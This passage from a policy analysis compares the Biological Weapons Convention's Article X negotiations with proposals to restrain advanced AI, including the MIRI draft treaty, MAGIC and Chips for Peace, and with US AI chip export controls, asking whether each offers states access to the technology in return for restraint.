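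The Non-Aligned Movement wanted a Cooperation Committee to monitor and review this help. Other states could accept a forum for consultation, but many of them objected to proposed powers that might have let the committee prescribe new measures under Article X and judge whether individual states were complying. A donor government would then have risked an official finding that it had given too little.

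Delegates generally agreed that export controls helped to stop the spread of biological weapons, but they disagreed about whether parties would still need them once a protocol was in force. China and several other states called for an end to all restrictions on trade between parties. The argument was that other members would have less reason to block a country's purchases if inspectors could check that its biological work was peaceful. Some delegations also wanted an international body to rule on refused exports. Exporting states answered that Article III made each government responsible for its own transfers, and that they could not hand this responsibility to a committee.

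The talks ended in 2001 without a protocol. In July of that year the United States rejected the chair's compromise text and said that further drafting would not fix it. John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, later defended the rejection by arguing that traditional arms control would not work for biological weapons, that inspections would endanger defence and business secrets, and that proliferators would use the protocol to undermine export controls.

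Only the last of these reasons relates directly to Article X. The disputes over cooperation and trade probably made the protocol harder to finish, since they took up time and may have slowed progress on other issues. But settling them would not have answered the American objections to verification. The Bush administration would probably have rejected the protocol even without a Cooperation Committee or language on trade.

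### A database that few states use

After the collapse, the parties turned to annual meetings and voluntary measures. In 2011 they created a database where states can offer or request assistance. They also encouraged one another to report what they had done under Article X. Reports have come only from 12 states, the European Union and the Global Partnership, an international programme against weapons of mass destruction.

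Even the reporting schedule was unclear. The English text called for reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates settled the meaning only in August 2026, when they found that the versions in the other five official languages all meant every two years, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Its author, Richard Guthrie, has followed BWC meetings for two decades.

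The database held 76 requests and 30 offers when researchers at Johns Hopkins University examined it for a study of Article X. States mostly asked for equipment, technology or stronger laboratories, while donors tended to offer help with nonproliferation or with national laws to implement the treaty. More offers of the same kind would therefore leave many requests unmet.

None of the people interviewed for the study could name a partnership that states had formed through the database. But some governments ask the treaty's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, to find them a donor. The unit searches the database's offers and introduces the two sides, which has reportedly led to partnerships that the database does not record. States may also be reluctant to post a request that reveals weaknesses in their defences against disease, even though only other parties to the treaty can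 see it.

Publicity about assistance can also discourage further assistance. In 2022 Russia alleged that Ukrainian public health laboratories with American support violated the BWC. Ukraine and the United States replied that they had publicly documented the work for years, and several other states called it a prime example of Article X in practice. Governments that see such accusations may hesitate to accept or offer similar help.

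### What diplomats and experts told Johns Hopkins

For the same study, the Johns Hopkins team conducted 35 interviews with 48 experts from 26 countries between June 2024 and January 2025. Eighteen were with people who worked on or with national delegations, seven with staff of international organisations, and ten with independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks to individuals and grouped the remarks by theme. Because they chose participants for their expertise and for a spread of regions and political views, the study shows which arguments are in circulation but not what share of the parties holds each one.

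The interviewees disagreed most about the treaty's purpose. Several delegations, particularly from developing countries and the Non-Aligned Movement, considered development one of its core aims. One participant spoke of a "grand bargain" in which states renounce biological weapons in exchange for access to biological tools. Others, mostly from richer countries, saw the BWC as a security treaty. They wanted Article X to focus on deliberate attacks and on helping states carry out their treaty obligations.

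These readings imply different spending. On the security reading, a donor might satisfy Article X by helping a government draft a law against biological weapons or secure a laboratory. On the bargain reading, the same government could also expect help with vaccine production or a biotechnology industry. The two kinds of aid overlap in practice, since a laboratory that can detect a natural outbreak can also detect an attack.

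Donors tend to cite the projects they fund as evidence that they comply with Article X, while recipients tend to cite unmet requests as evidence that donors do not. The recipients' test is too strict, because if Article X obliged parties to satisfy every request, a single unmet one would put all of them in breach. The donors' test is equally poor, because a donor that can count any project it likes could hardly ever fail. A drafter could avoid both problems by fixing a minimum contribution for each party.

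The researchers propose a scheme in which every party would pay a compulsory share towards a short list of activities close to the treaty's core purpose, such as laboratory security and preparation for attacks. The parties would agree on the list by consensus, so no donor could complain of having to fund something it opposed. Broader public health work would rely on voluntary contributions, and the treaty body's only role there would be to match donors with recipients. Commercial biotechnology would stay outside the scheme, which would probably disappoint the states that most want it.

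### Export controls and sanctions in the interviews

Interviewees from all regions and income groups broadly supported export controls, although some delegations have attacked them for decades. Many saw Articles III and X as complementary. Some, including members of the Non-Aligned Movement, accepted that controls make cooperation easier by reassuring suppliers, a familiar argument in nuclear trade. Another nonaligned delegation agreed that controls need not obstruct legitimate work if governments apply them properly, but warned that controls are easy to manipulate.

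The interviews behind this finding probably understate opposition. The researchers sent nearly 150 invitations to 84 delegations, and most went unanswered. They could not interview several of the states that care most about export controls and sanctions, some of which may have been unwilling to talk to an American organisation. The researchers used those states' earlier statements to fill the gap.

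Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have been especially critical of American sanctions, which they say keep out medical and biological supplies in violation of Article X. The United States and other donors answer that they refuse few legitimate transfers and make exceptions for health and humanitarian goods. Several interviewees, some from donor countries, acknowledged that these exceptions do not always work. A company may decide that a small sale is not worth the paperwork, or fear trouble with the government of a country where it does business.

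As in nuclear trade, official figures on refusals miss such cases. They can also mislead because refusals that make up a tiny fraction of a large exporter's trade may still be a large fraction of what one poor country or one laboratory is trying to buy. The available evidence suggests that refusals are uncommon overall, but it does not show how much sanctions harm the countries under them.

### The Working Group of 2023 to 2026

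At the ninth review conference in 2022, the parties created a Working Group to strengthen the BWC "in all its aspects". They asked it to recommend one mechanism for cooperation under Article X and another for reviewing advances in science. The group also covers verification, which had been off the agenda for most of the time since 2001. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block the whole package. CBW Events reported that the vast majority of delegations supported the direction of the talks, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

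Under the cooperation mechanism, a steering group would draw up a programme of assistance, and an advisory group open to all parties would consider and approve it. Review conferences would keep ultimate control. A 2024 proposal by Canada and the Philippines gave the steering group 20 members and added a voluntary trust fund and extra staff. By then, most of the competing proposals had moved towards a mechanism that would arrange help but could not judge compliance or overturn export refusals, powers that had caused trouble in the 1990s.

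The BWC has far fewer resources than the NPT, whose parties can draw on the IAEA's assistance programme. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit has four staff members, and the treaty has no assistance budget of its own. The BWC Working Group draft of October 2025 would have increased the staff to seven. By February 2026 delegates had agreed to expand the unit but left the number of staff blank, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

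#### Who may pay into the fund

Delegates first discussed a trust fund with compulsory contributions, but switched to voluntary ones to seek consensus. They then disagreed about who could donate. In August 2026 the United States objected to money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, without making its reasons clear. According to CBW Events, every other delegation that spoke about this in one plenary debate favoured a wider pool of donors. Barring donors that are not parties would exclude the European Union, which is not a state. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to give money if the EU could not.

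To separate the easy issue from the hard one, Canada and South Africa put contributions from parties in one paragraph and those from other donors in another. Under one option, an outside donation would go ahead unless a party objected in writing by a deadline. The United Nations transcript of the 19 August meeting shows that the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, then asked delegates to accept a sentence that only encouraged parties to contribute according to their capacities. Niger declined to approve it until the question of other donors was settled. The session ended without agreement on the fund.

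#### Sanctions and the word "should"

The dispute over sanctions and refused exports was even harder to settle. Meyer set it aside at first, then asked India and Norway to seek a compromise. India suggested that parties use the advisory group to discuss opportunities for cooperation and obstacles to it. They could submit reports and share their experience, and the group could then issue a factual report. This would give countries under sanctions a regular place to complain, while exporting countries would keep control of export licences.

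Delegates on both sides helped shape the text, but at the closing meeting on 21 August they disagreed over one verb. Under the draft, the advisory group "should" provide the factual report. The United States, supported by Germany, asked to restore the earlier "may", while Iran wanted the stronger "will". According to the United Nations transcript, the meeting left all three options open. The choice would determine whether a group that includes the sanctioning states could avoid reporting on the subject.

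Delegates at the session accepted a paragraph on restrictions on transfers after rewording it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. They also agreed on one of its two subparagraphs. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, an assessment by the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists transfer controls among the issues that remained deeply contested.

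#### The draft after August 2026

Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report by December 2025 and about 70 per cent by February 2026. After the August session the figure was 93.5 per cent, including text that they had accepted only in informal talks. These percentages make the negotiations look closer to success than they were, because the remaining text contained the oldest disputes and every agreed paragraph was provisional until the parties accepted the whole report.

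The Working Group's tenth and last session, a five-day meeting, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates that day to reach consensus and to give the new mechanisms enough people and resources. The session had not yet produced an agreement, and the tenth review conference in 2027 would still have to adopt any recommendations.

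### Moving the work to a treaty without Article X

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if the parties failed to agree. Guthrie heard some delegates wonder whether another forum might work better. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie suggests the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

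The protocol could plausibly cover investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice those investigations need. It has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism. These were private remarks, and no delegation had formally proposed the move.

The idea of moving security work from the BWC to the Geneva Protocol shows that a disputed promise of benefits may lead frustrated states to take that work elsewhere. But the Geneva Protocol would be a poor substitute because it does not ban developing or possessing biological weapons, so work under it would address only part of the problem. States that value Article X would also have little reason to support a move that removed their main source of leverage.

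### The seven questions applied to Article X

| Question | Answer for Article X |
|---|---|
| What does the state give up? | Nothing under Article X itself. Article I requires every party to renounce biological weapons, but the treaty has no routine inspections. |
| What do the other parties promise? | To facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information, help to develop peaceful biology, and avoid hampering development |
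| To whom? | All parties, with no special mention of developing countries |
| Duty or permission? | A duty, but with no agreed standard for judging a breach |
| Who pays? | No answer in the text. In practice, donors choose and fund their own projects. |
| What conditions apply? | Peaceful purposes and the ban on transfers in Article III. Exporters add licensing rules, and some states impose sanctions. |
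| What can a state do when a supplier refuses? | Ask for consultations under Article V, complain at a review conference, look for another supplier or withdraw from the treaty |

The proposed mechanism would only modestly improve how Article X handles payment and export refusals. Recipients could apply to a common fund, but its size would depend on what donors chose to give. If a government blocked the sale of a fermenter, the buyer's government could raise the matter in the advisory group, but only the exporting government could reverse the decision.

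## Checking AI restraint proposals for a promise of access

The nuclear and biological treaties both promise civilian access in their articles, however vaguely. Most proposals to restrain advanced AI promise less. The most detailed draft treaty would let its members keep using AI under supervision, but it would not oblige anyone to supply or help them. Other proposals recommend offering benefits to attract members but don't include those benefits in their terms. Two earlier designs do make sharing a commitment, though only in outline.

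None of these proposals is in force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. It covers the risks of AI systems in general and sets no special obligations for the most capable models.

### What members of the MIRI draft would give up

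In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction. They want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers can do so safely, which they think may take decades. The treaty has fifteen articles, each with a commentary.

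The draft's main restraint is a set of limits on training. Anyone in a member state could do a training run below 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code and data to a new technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either inspector could refuse. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as further training of more than 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before the treaty.

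Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so the treaty would forbid another run of that size. But people could keep using existing models. A government could freely use up to 10²² FLOP to adapt an open model to a national language, and up to 10²³ with the inspectors' approval.

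Members would also have 120 days to place every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors would monitor its use. Owners would keep their chips. The draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable.

The United States and China would control the regime through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and its own amendments would take effect without a vote by other states. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the vetoes and the double approval for monitored training runs.

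### Whether the MIRI draft gives members a right to access or aid

The only general statement about benefits is in the preamble, where the parties declare that they are "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". The MIRI commentary says this follows the example of the NPT's preamble. The NPT also addresses benefits in an operative article, Article IV, but the commentary uses only Articles I, III and VIII as precedents. It also borrows heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention, though not from Article XI, which covers economic and technological development.

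Four of the draft's articles come closer to a promise of access:

- Article I allows members to own and operate AI chips under supervision and denies this to everyone else.
- Article IV allows the technical body to grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. These could permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the verb is "may", and either council member could veto an exception.
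- Article VI creates a "presumption of approval" for sales of AI chips between members. Equipment for making chips has no such presumption, and each transfer would need the council's consensus.
- Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

The presumption in Article VI is the most useful of these to a country that wants to buy chips. A buyer may have to persuade a foreign government to license the sale under export controls, whereas the draft would normally require the technical body to let the sale proceed. But the presumption helps only a buyer that has found a willing seller and can pay.

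Under Article XIII, other members would get no access to models that developers train under the technical body's supervision unless the owner agreed, although the body itself may test them. The council members would pay for the regime's regular budget, which spares poorer states the cost of inspections, but the budget sets aside nothing for training, equipment or computing time.

Suppose a group of hospitals in a member state wants to train a model to read medical scans, using 5 × 10²² FLOP and 64 H100 chips. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $2 million. If the hospitals found a seller, the technical body would probably approve the transfer, which requires 14 days' notice. The hospitals would have to install the chips in a declared facility, disclose their code and data, and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would then decide whether the nine-day training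 run could begin. If the American inspector refused, the hospitals' government could complain to the Executive Council, where the United States has a veto.

No operative clause in the draft therefore gives a member a right to receive access or aid. Members would be allowed to use what they can buy or build, within the treaty's limits. The paper that accompanies the articles says participation "could also be encouraged with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure", and mentions economic sanctions for cases that need stronger incentives. An appendix on how governments might build up to the treaty in stages also includes "pooled resource mechanisms", which would let countries benefit from AI without running a full programme of their own. But the paper presents those stages as a hypothetical path, and the treaty text does not include the pooled resources.

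### Staying outside the MIRI treaty, or leaving it

The draft relies mainly on restricting chip sales to non-members to make membership attractive. Sales of AI chips to non-members would be denied by default. Members would also need authorisation to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes many ordinary processors. According to the commentary, being able to make and own chips without provoking a response from other states is a "positive incentive" to join.

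This incentive would be strongest for a country that plans to build data centres. A country that only wants to use AI might lose little by staying out, because the draft does not stop outsiders from renting chips in member states or using models over the internet. The authors suggest members could close both routes if necessary. That would make joining more attractive by leaving non-members worse off, without giving members anything more.

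Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After it left, members could still take "Protective Actions" against it, including military strikes as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A government unhappy with its access to AI could not credibly threaten to leave, since it would lose the AI infrastructure it already had.

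### Two plans built from controls

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* is a national security strategy for leading states. Its nonproliferation pillar has three parts: tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into AI systems to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing them. None of the three is an offer to other countries. These measures chiefly target terrorists and other rogue actors, and nobody would offer a terrorist group civilian benefits in return for restraint. But chip controls also affect ordinary buyers in countries that have done nothing wrong, and these countries have no agreement to cite when a supplier turns them away.

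*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use three kinds of control to stop training runs above a set size. Technical controls would build limits into the hardware, for example by making a chip cluster shut down when it exceeds a ceiling. Registries and checks on customers would trace chips from the factory to the user. Regulation would determine who may make, sell and use advanced chips, and on what terms.

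A promise of access would fit among those terms, since a regulator that sets quotas for computing power could reserve part of them for poorer countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues list export controls and limits on production as their regulatory tools. They name the NPT as one of their models and say they take from it legal instruments, verification and cooperation between institutions.

### Benefits recommended as an inducement

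*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses incentives separately from the treaty it recommends. The three researchers reviewed earlier proposals and then designed a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only with strict oversight. Government AI safety institutes would test each model during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause the work.

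The recommended provisions cover the threshold, model audits, company audits, duties on cloud providers and verification, but include no benefits for member states. In the conclusion, however, the researchers say that an effective agreement may need incentives, and that benefit sharing and trade are the most promising. They exclude global inequality from their scope because the proposals they reviewed do not directly address it.

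This gap could affect a country soon after it joins. The audits depend on safety institutes, which in early 2025 existed only in the EU and a handful of rich countries. A member without one would have to rely on foreign auditors or pay to train its own. Scholefield and colleagues mention a suggestion for regional institutes to support such countries, but the treaty does not include it. Drafters could make this support an obligation fairly easily, because it would require sharing testing expertise but not chips or model weights.

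The same review describes two proposals for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas suggest offering market access and benefit sharing to encourage states to take part. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues make "realizing and sharing global benefits" one of three objectives and list nine possible protocols. This approach could give benefits the same legal standing as restraint. It could also leave the benefits undelivered, as happened with the NPT's Article V, which depended on a later agreement that was never concluded. Villalobos and Maas recommend that negotiators name the protocols and set timelines for them at the start, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

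Other designs use trade as the inducement. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organisation certify whether states enforce common standards for civilian AI. To obtain a certificate, a state would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country with good regulators could protect its access to foreign markets, but a country that could not afford them might lose that access even if it had not refused any restraint. The outline of the scheme in Scholefield and colleagues' review includes no fund to help such a country qualify.

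Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar arrangement, the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield calls it an NPT for AI and would build it on existing chip export controls. States could import advanced chips if an international agency had certified their rules for the most powerful AI systems. The agreement is closer to Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, than to Article IV, because a certified state would be eligible to buy chips but would have no claim to help in buying them.

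### Two designs that make sharing a commitment

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban it everywhere else. In return, the consortium would distribute the benefits equitably among the states that signed.

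MAGIC would require members to give up more than the other designs would, since none could develop advanced AI of its own. This probably explains why sharing is central to the proposal. A state that hands a whole industry to a joint laboratory will want a share of what the laboratory produces. But "equitably" could mean equally, by population or by financial contribution, and the shares of India, Norway and the United States would vary greatly depending on which was chosen.

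Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies form a group with three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI. They would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undermining the first two.

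*Chips for Peace* comes closest of these proposals to a restraint-for-access bargain because it ranks sharing equally with regulation and control. But it is still an outline of principles, and to answer the seven questions a drafter would have to add a lot, including how much would be shared, who would pay and what remedy a country would have if it received nothing. Diplomats negotiating the NPT faced the same task in 1967 and settled for the phrase "the fullest possible exchange".

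### Proposals from 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses a scenario to recommend a policy called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

Publishing research would benefit even countries that have not signed anything, and no government could take the knowledge back later, whereas one could cut off a subscription to a foreign model. The research would still be most useful to countries that have chips and engineers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, welcomes the plan's openness but objects that it has no procedures for making decisions. Without them, a country that thought others were holding back research might have nowhere to take its complaint.

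Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when such limits should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft, and expects them to press other states to join. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safely relaxing the cap.

An end date does not give a state access to AI, but it does make the restraint less burdensome. A country with no large data centres in 2026 might accept a ten-year cap more readily than one that could last for generations. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration. It suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a long record of success in AI safety research, but does not include them in its articles.

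World leaders have begun to discuss restraint and development together. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations in September 2026 for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, and asked for practical solutions. Capacity-building usually means help with skills, institutions and equipment, so it would belong in a treaty as a duty to help.

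### The proposals compared

The table groups the last three of the seven questions in one column because few of the proposals give enough detail to answer them separately.

| Proposal | What states give up | Access promised, and to whom | Duty or permission | Payment, conditions and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters and some research | Members may own AI chips and buy them from one another | Permission | No payer for access. Inspectors must be able to monitor the chips. A refused member can complain to the Executive Council. |
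| *Superintelligence Strategy*, nonproliferation pillar | Nothing by agreement, as leading states impose the controls | None in the pillar's three measures | Neither | Buyers depend on the supplier's controls |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Training above a threshold without audits | None in the provisions, but its authors recommend benefit sharing and trade | Neither | None in the provisions |
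| Compute Pause Button | Training above a compute ceiling | Use of advanced chips by authorised users | Permission | Licences and customer checks |
| Civilian AI certification | Freedom to set lower standards or trade AI products with uncertified states | Trade in AI products, for certified states | Non-party exclusion | A state that fails certification loses the trade |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Unregulated frontier AI | Imports of advanced chips, for certified states | Permission | Certification of national rules |
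| MAGIC | All advanced AI development outside the consortium | An equitable share of benefits, for signatories | Commitment, in outline | Members support the consortium jointly |
| *Chips for Peace* | Unregulated frontier AI | Benefits of safe AI, especially for countries that would otherwise miss out | Commitment, in outline | Members regulate at home and restrict exports to outsiders |
| Plan A in *AI 2040* | Secret AI research and a race to superintelligence | Published research, for everyone | Part of the recommended deal | Free to read, but users need their own chips |

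Given these differences, it is unfair to say that AI proposals in general "forgot" benefits. The MIRI draft and the conditional treaty both discuss benefits as a reason to join, but their operative terms, which are what a government would sign, omit benefits. MAGIC and *Chips for Peace* include benefits but give too little detail about them.

The burden of joining varies as much as the benefit. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A modest benefit might be a fair return for accepting the highest threshold but a very poor one for accepting the lowest, which would regulate many small projects.

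### What scholars have borrowed from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) examines 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works apply nuclear precedents to four problems: governing a new technology in its early years, managing security risks between states, designing international institutions and agreements, and regulating safety at home. Civilian access is not listed as a separate problem, although it could fall under institutions and agreements.

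Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ a great deal, because it can supply concepts and warnings and make ambitious policies seem thinkable. The MIRI draft uses precedents mostly for the last purpose. It says earlier treaties show that governments can adopt such measures but don't prove that the measures would work for AI. It cites precedents for caps, inspections, export bans and withdrawal notices, though precedents for assistance were just as easy to find in some of the same treaties.

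### Possible defences of leaving benefits out

Supporters of restraint proposals could reply that shared safety is the benefit. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a country that helps prevent it gains more than it would from any supply of chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI treaty, argues that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would destroy its owner too.

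Greater safety is a good reason for a government to want the treaty to exist, but a weaker reason to join it. If the United States and China stop, a country without large data centres is safer whether or not it has signed, and it avoids inspections by staying out. The NPT also promised everyone greater safety, but its negotiators found that other governments still wanted more.

The argument becomes stronger if small countries could one day build dangerous systems. The MIRI paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²² in a little over four years. The paper's research restrictions are meant to break this trend. If they failed, the coalition would need many more countries to cooperate, and those countries would have more leverage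 to ask for something in return.

Another defence is that existing AI stays available. The MIRI draft protects the use of current models, and nobody can recall the open ones. This may be enough for a country that already has good access. But preserving the present distribution does least for the countries with the least access. AI chips last only a few years, and the Executive Council could limit production to replacements and "modest expansion". The draft has no rule for dividing a limited supply, so countries that start late might find that richer members had already bought most of it. Access to closed models would also remain uncertain, as it was for the partner countries that briefly lost Mythos in 2026.

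Scher and colleagues also think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. The supply of chips supports this view, because a country that wants to build data centres has few suppliers to choose from. By their account, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

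The history of the NPT suggests that power and inducements work together. The United States and the Soviet Union dominated the negotiations, yet they accepted stronger language on civilian cooperation from states such as Italy, Mexico and Nigeria. Pressure also has limits once a state decides to leave. MIRI's paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The treaty it proposes also relies on local authorities to find hidden chips, protect whistleblowers and keep track of researchers. Reluctant governments could do all of this badly without openly breaking the treaty.

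The draft could have included at least a placeholder for assistance, even if it is only illustrative and governments would negotiate benefits later. The paper describes its numbers as guesses and leaves many details to annexes, but the draft is already specific about restraint. It gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and caps surprise inspections at 20 a year in each country.

### How well the nuclear precedent fits AI

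Countries give up more by restricting AI than they did by forgoing nuclear weapons, which strengthens the case for compensation, although critics of the nuclear analogy might say this difference makes Article IV a poor model for AI. The talk about the MIRI treaty acknowledges that AI's perceived benefits and market are much larger than those of earlier restricted technologies. A country that gave up nuclear weapons in 1968 could still pursue almost every civilian use of nuclear energy. A country that caps AI training may also give up better medicines or faster growth, because the same general-purpose model could serve both safe and dangerous ends.

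Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three possible regimes for AI, based on nonproliferation, verification or an international monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. A promise of access is needed under any of them, but the need would probably be greatest under a monopoly such as MAGIC, whose members would have no other legal source of advanced AI.

The nuclear analogy is less reliable as a guide to what states should share. A country that buys a reactor keeps it even if relations with the supplier sour, although it may still need foreign fuel and parts. But it can lose access to AI run in a foreign data centre within hours. If drafters copied Article IV's duty to "facilitate" exchange into an AI treaty, a supplier could meet that duty by providing online access and then switch that access off.

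## Checking chip export controls and current offers of AI access

No treaty decides who gets advanced AI, so the governments and companies that control the technology decide. By December 2026, more than a billion people used consumer AI services, and anyone could download capable models whose weights Chinese developers had published. Access to large stocks of chips and to unreleased models was much tighter. Suppliers have only once tied access to state commitments on a worldwide scale, in the American Diffusion framework of January 2025, which the US government abandoned two days before companies had to comply.

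| What a country might want | Who could get it in December 2026 | What the supplier asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced American chips | Buyers in many countries freely, and buyers in listed countries with a US licence | Payment, and no diversion to restricted users |
| Chinese AI chips | Mainly buyers in China | Payment |
| Computing time in foreign data centres | Most paying customers, with a licence rule for large-scale supply to Chinese companies | Payment |
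| Finished closed models | People and companies in the countries that a developer serves | A subscription or free account, and respect for the terms of use |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with suitable hardware | Little beyond the terms of the model's licence |
| Unreleased frontier models | Partners that the developer picks, if the US government allows it | Terms that the developer sets |

In none of these cases did access normally depend on a government's promise to limit its own AI development.

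### How the American chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists the chips and destinations that require an export licence. Officials judge each application by the buyer, the destination and the likely use. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the seller shows a strong reason to approve. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan has to follow them.

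In October 2022, BIS issued its first major AI chip controls, which were aimed at China and covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A year later, BIS added more types of equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

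Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for advanced AI, whether military or civilian. Nuclear suppliers have to argue that refusing a sale guards against weapons, because Article IV of the NPT protects all other uses. No treaty gives buyers of AI chips a comparable argument, and American officials can refuse a sale even when the chips are for purely commercial use.

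### The Diffusion framework of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy without limit. China and other "countries of concern" stayed under the existing restrictions. Buyers elsewhere could purchase chips up to set limits, which rose if the buyer or its government accepted conditions. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the main routes for buying chips.

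| Route | Who could use it | Amount | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied exemption | Buyers in 18 countries and territories | No limit | A place on the American list |
| Small order | Universities, hospitals and similar buyers | About 1,700 advanced chips per order | None, and the chips did not count towards the national cap |
| National cap | Companies without trusted status | 50,000 chips per country | A licence |
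| Government arrangement | Governments that signed one with the United States | 100,000 chips per country | Alignment on export controls, clean energy and technology security |
| National trusted status | Companies based outside the countries of concern | 320,000 chips over two years | Security standards |
| Universal trusted status | Companies based in close allies | Up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI capacity, placed in other countries | Security standards |

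Suppose a Brazilian cloud company had wanted 80,000 chips for a new campus. The national cap would have blocked the purchase, even if nobody else in Brazil had bought any. Brazil's government could have raised the cap to 100,000 by signing an arrangement. Or the company could have applied for national trusted status, so that its chips would not have counted against Brazil's cap. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that status required proof of secure ownership, vetted staff, a secure supply chain and compliance with FedRAMP High, a strict American standard for government cloud services.

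These quantities were large when the framework appeared. A country with a doubled cap could have owned slightly more computing power than Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, was running in late 2026 at one of China's largest AI data centres.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the exchange as access for those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". That makes the framework the closest AI has come so far to a bargain that trades restraint for access. It quantified the benefit, which neither Article IV nor Article X does, and specified what governments had to do to get more.

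The government arrangement was still a weak bargain by the standards of a treaty. States would have agreed to guard American technology and help restrict sales to others, but not to limit their own AI development. In return, they would have been allowed to buy at the market price from companies that remained free to sell to someone else. BIS also declined to set quotas for later years because security needs and the industry were changing too fast.

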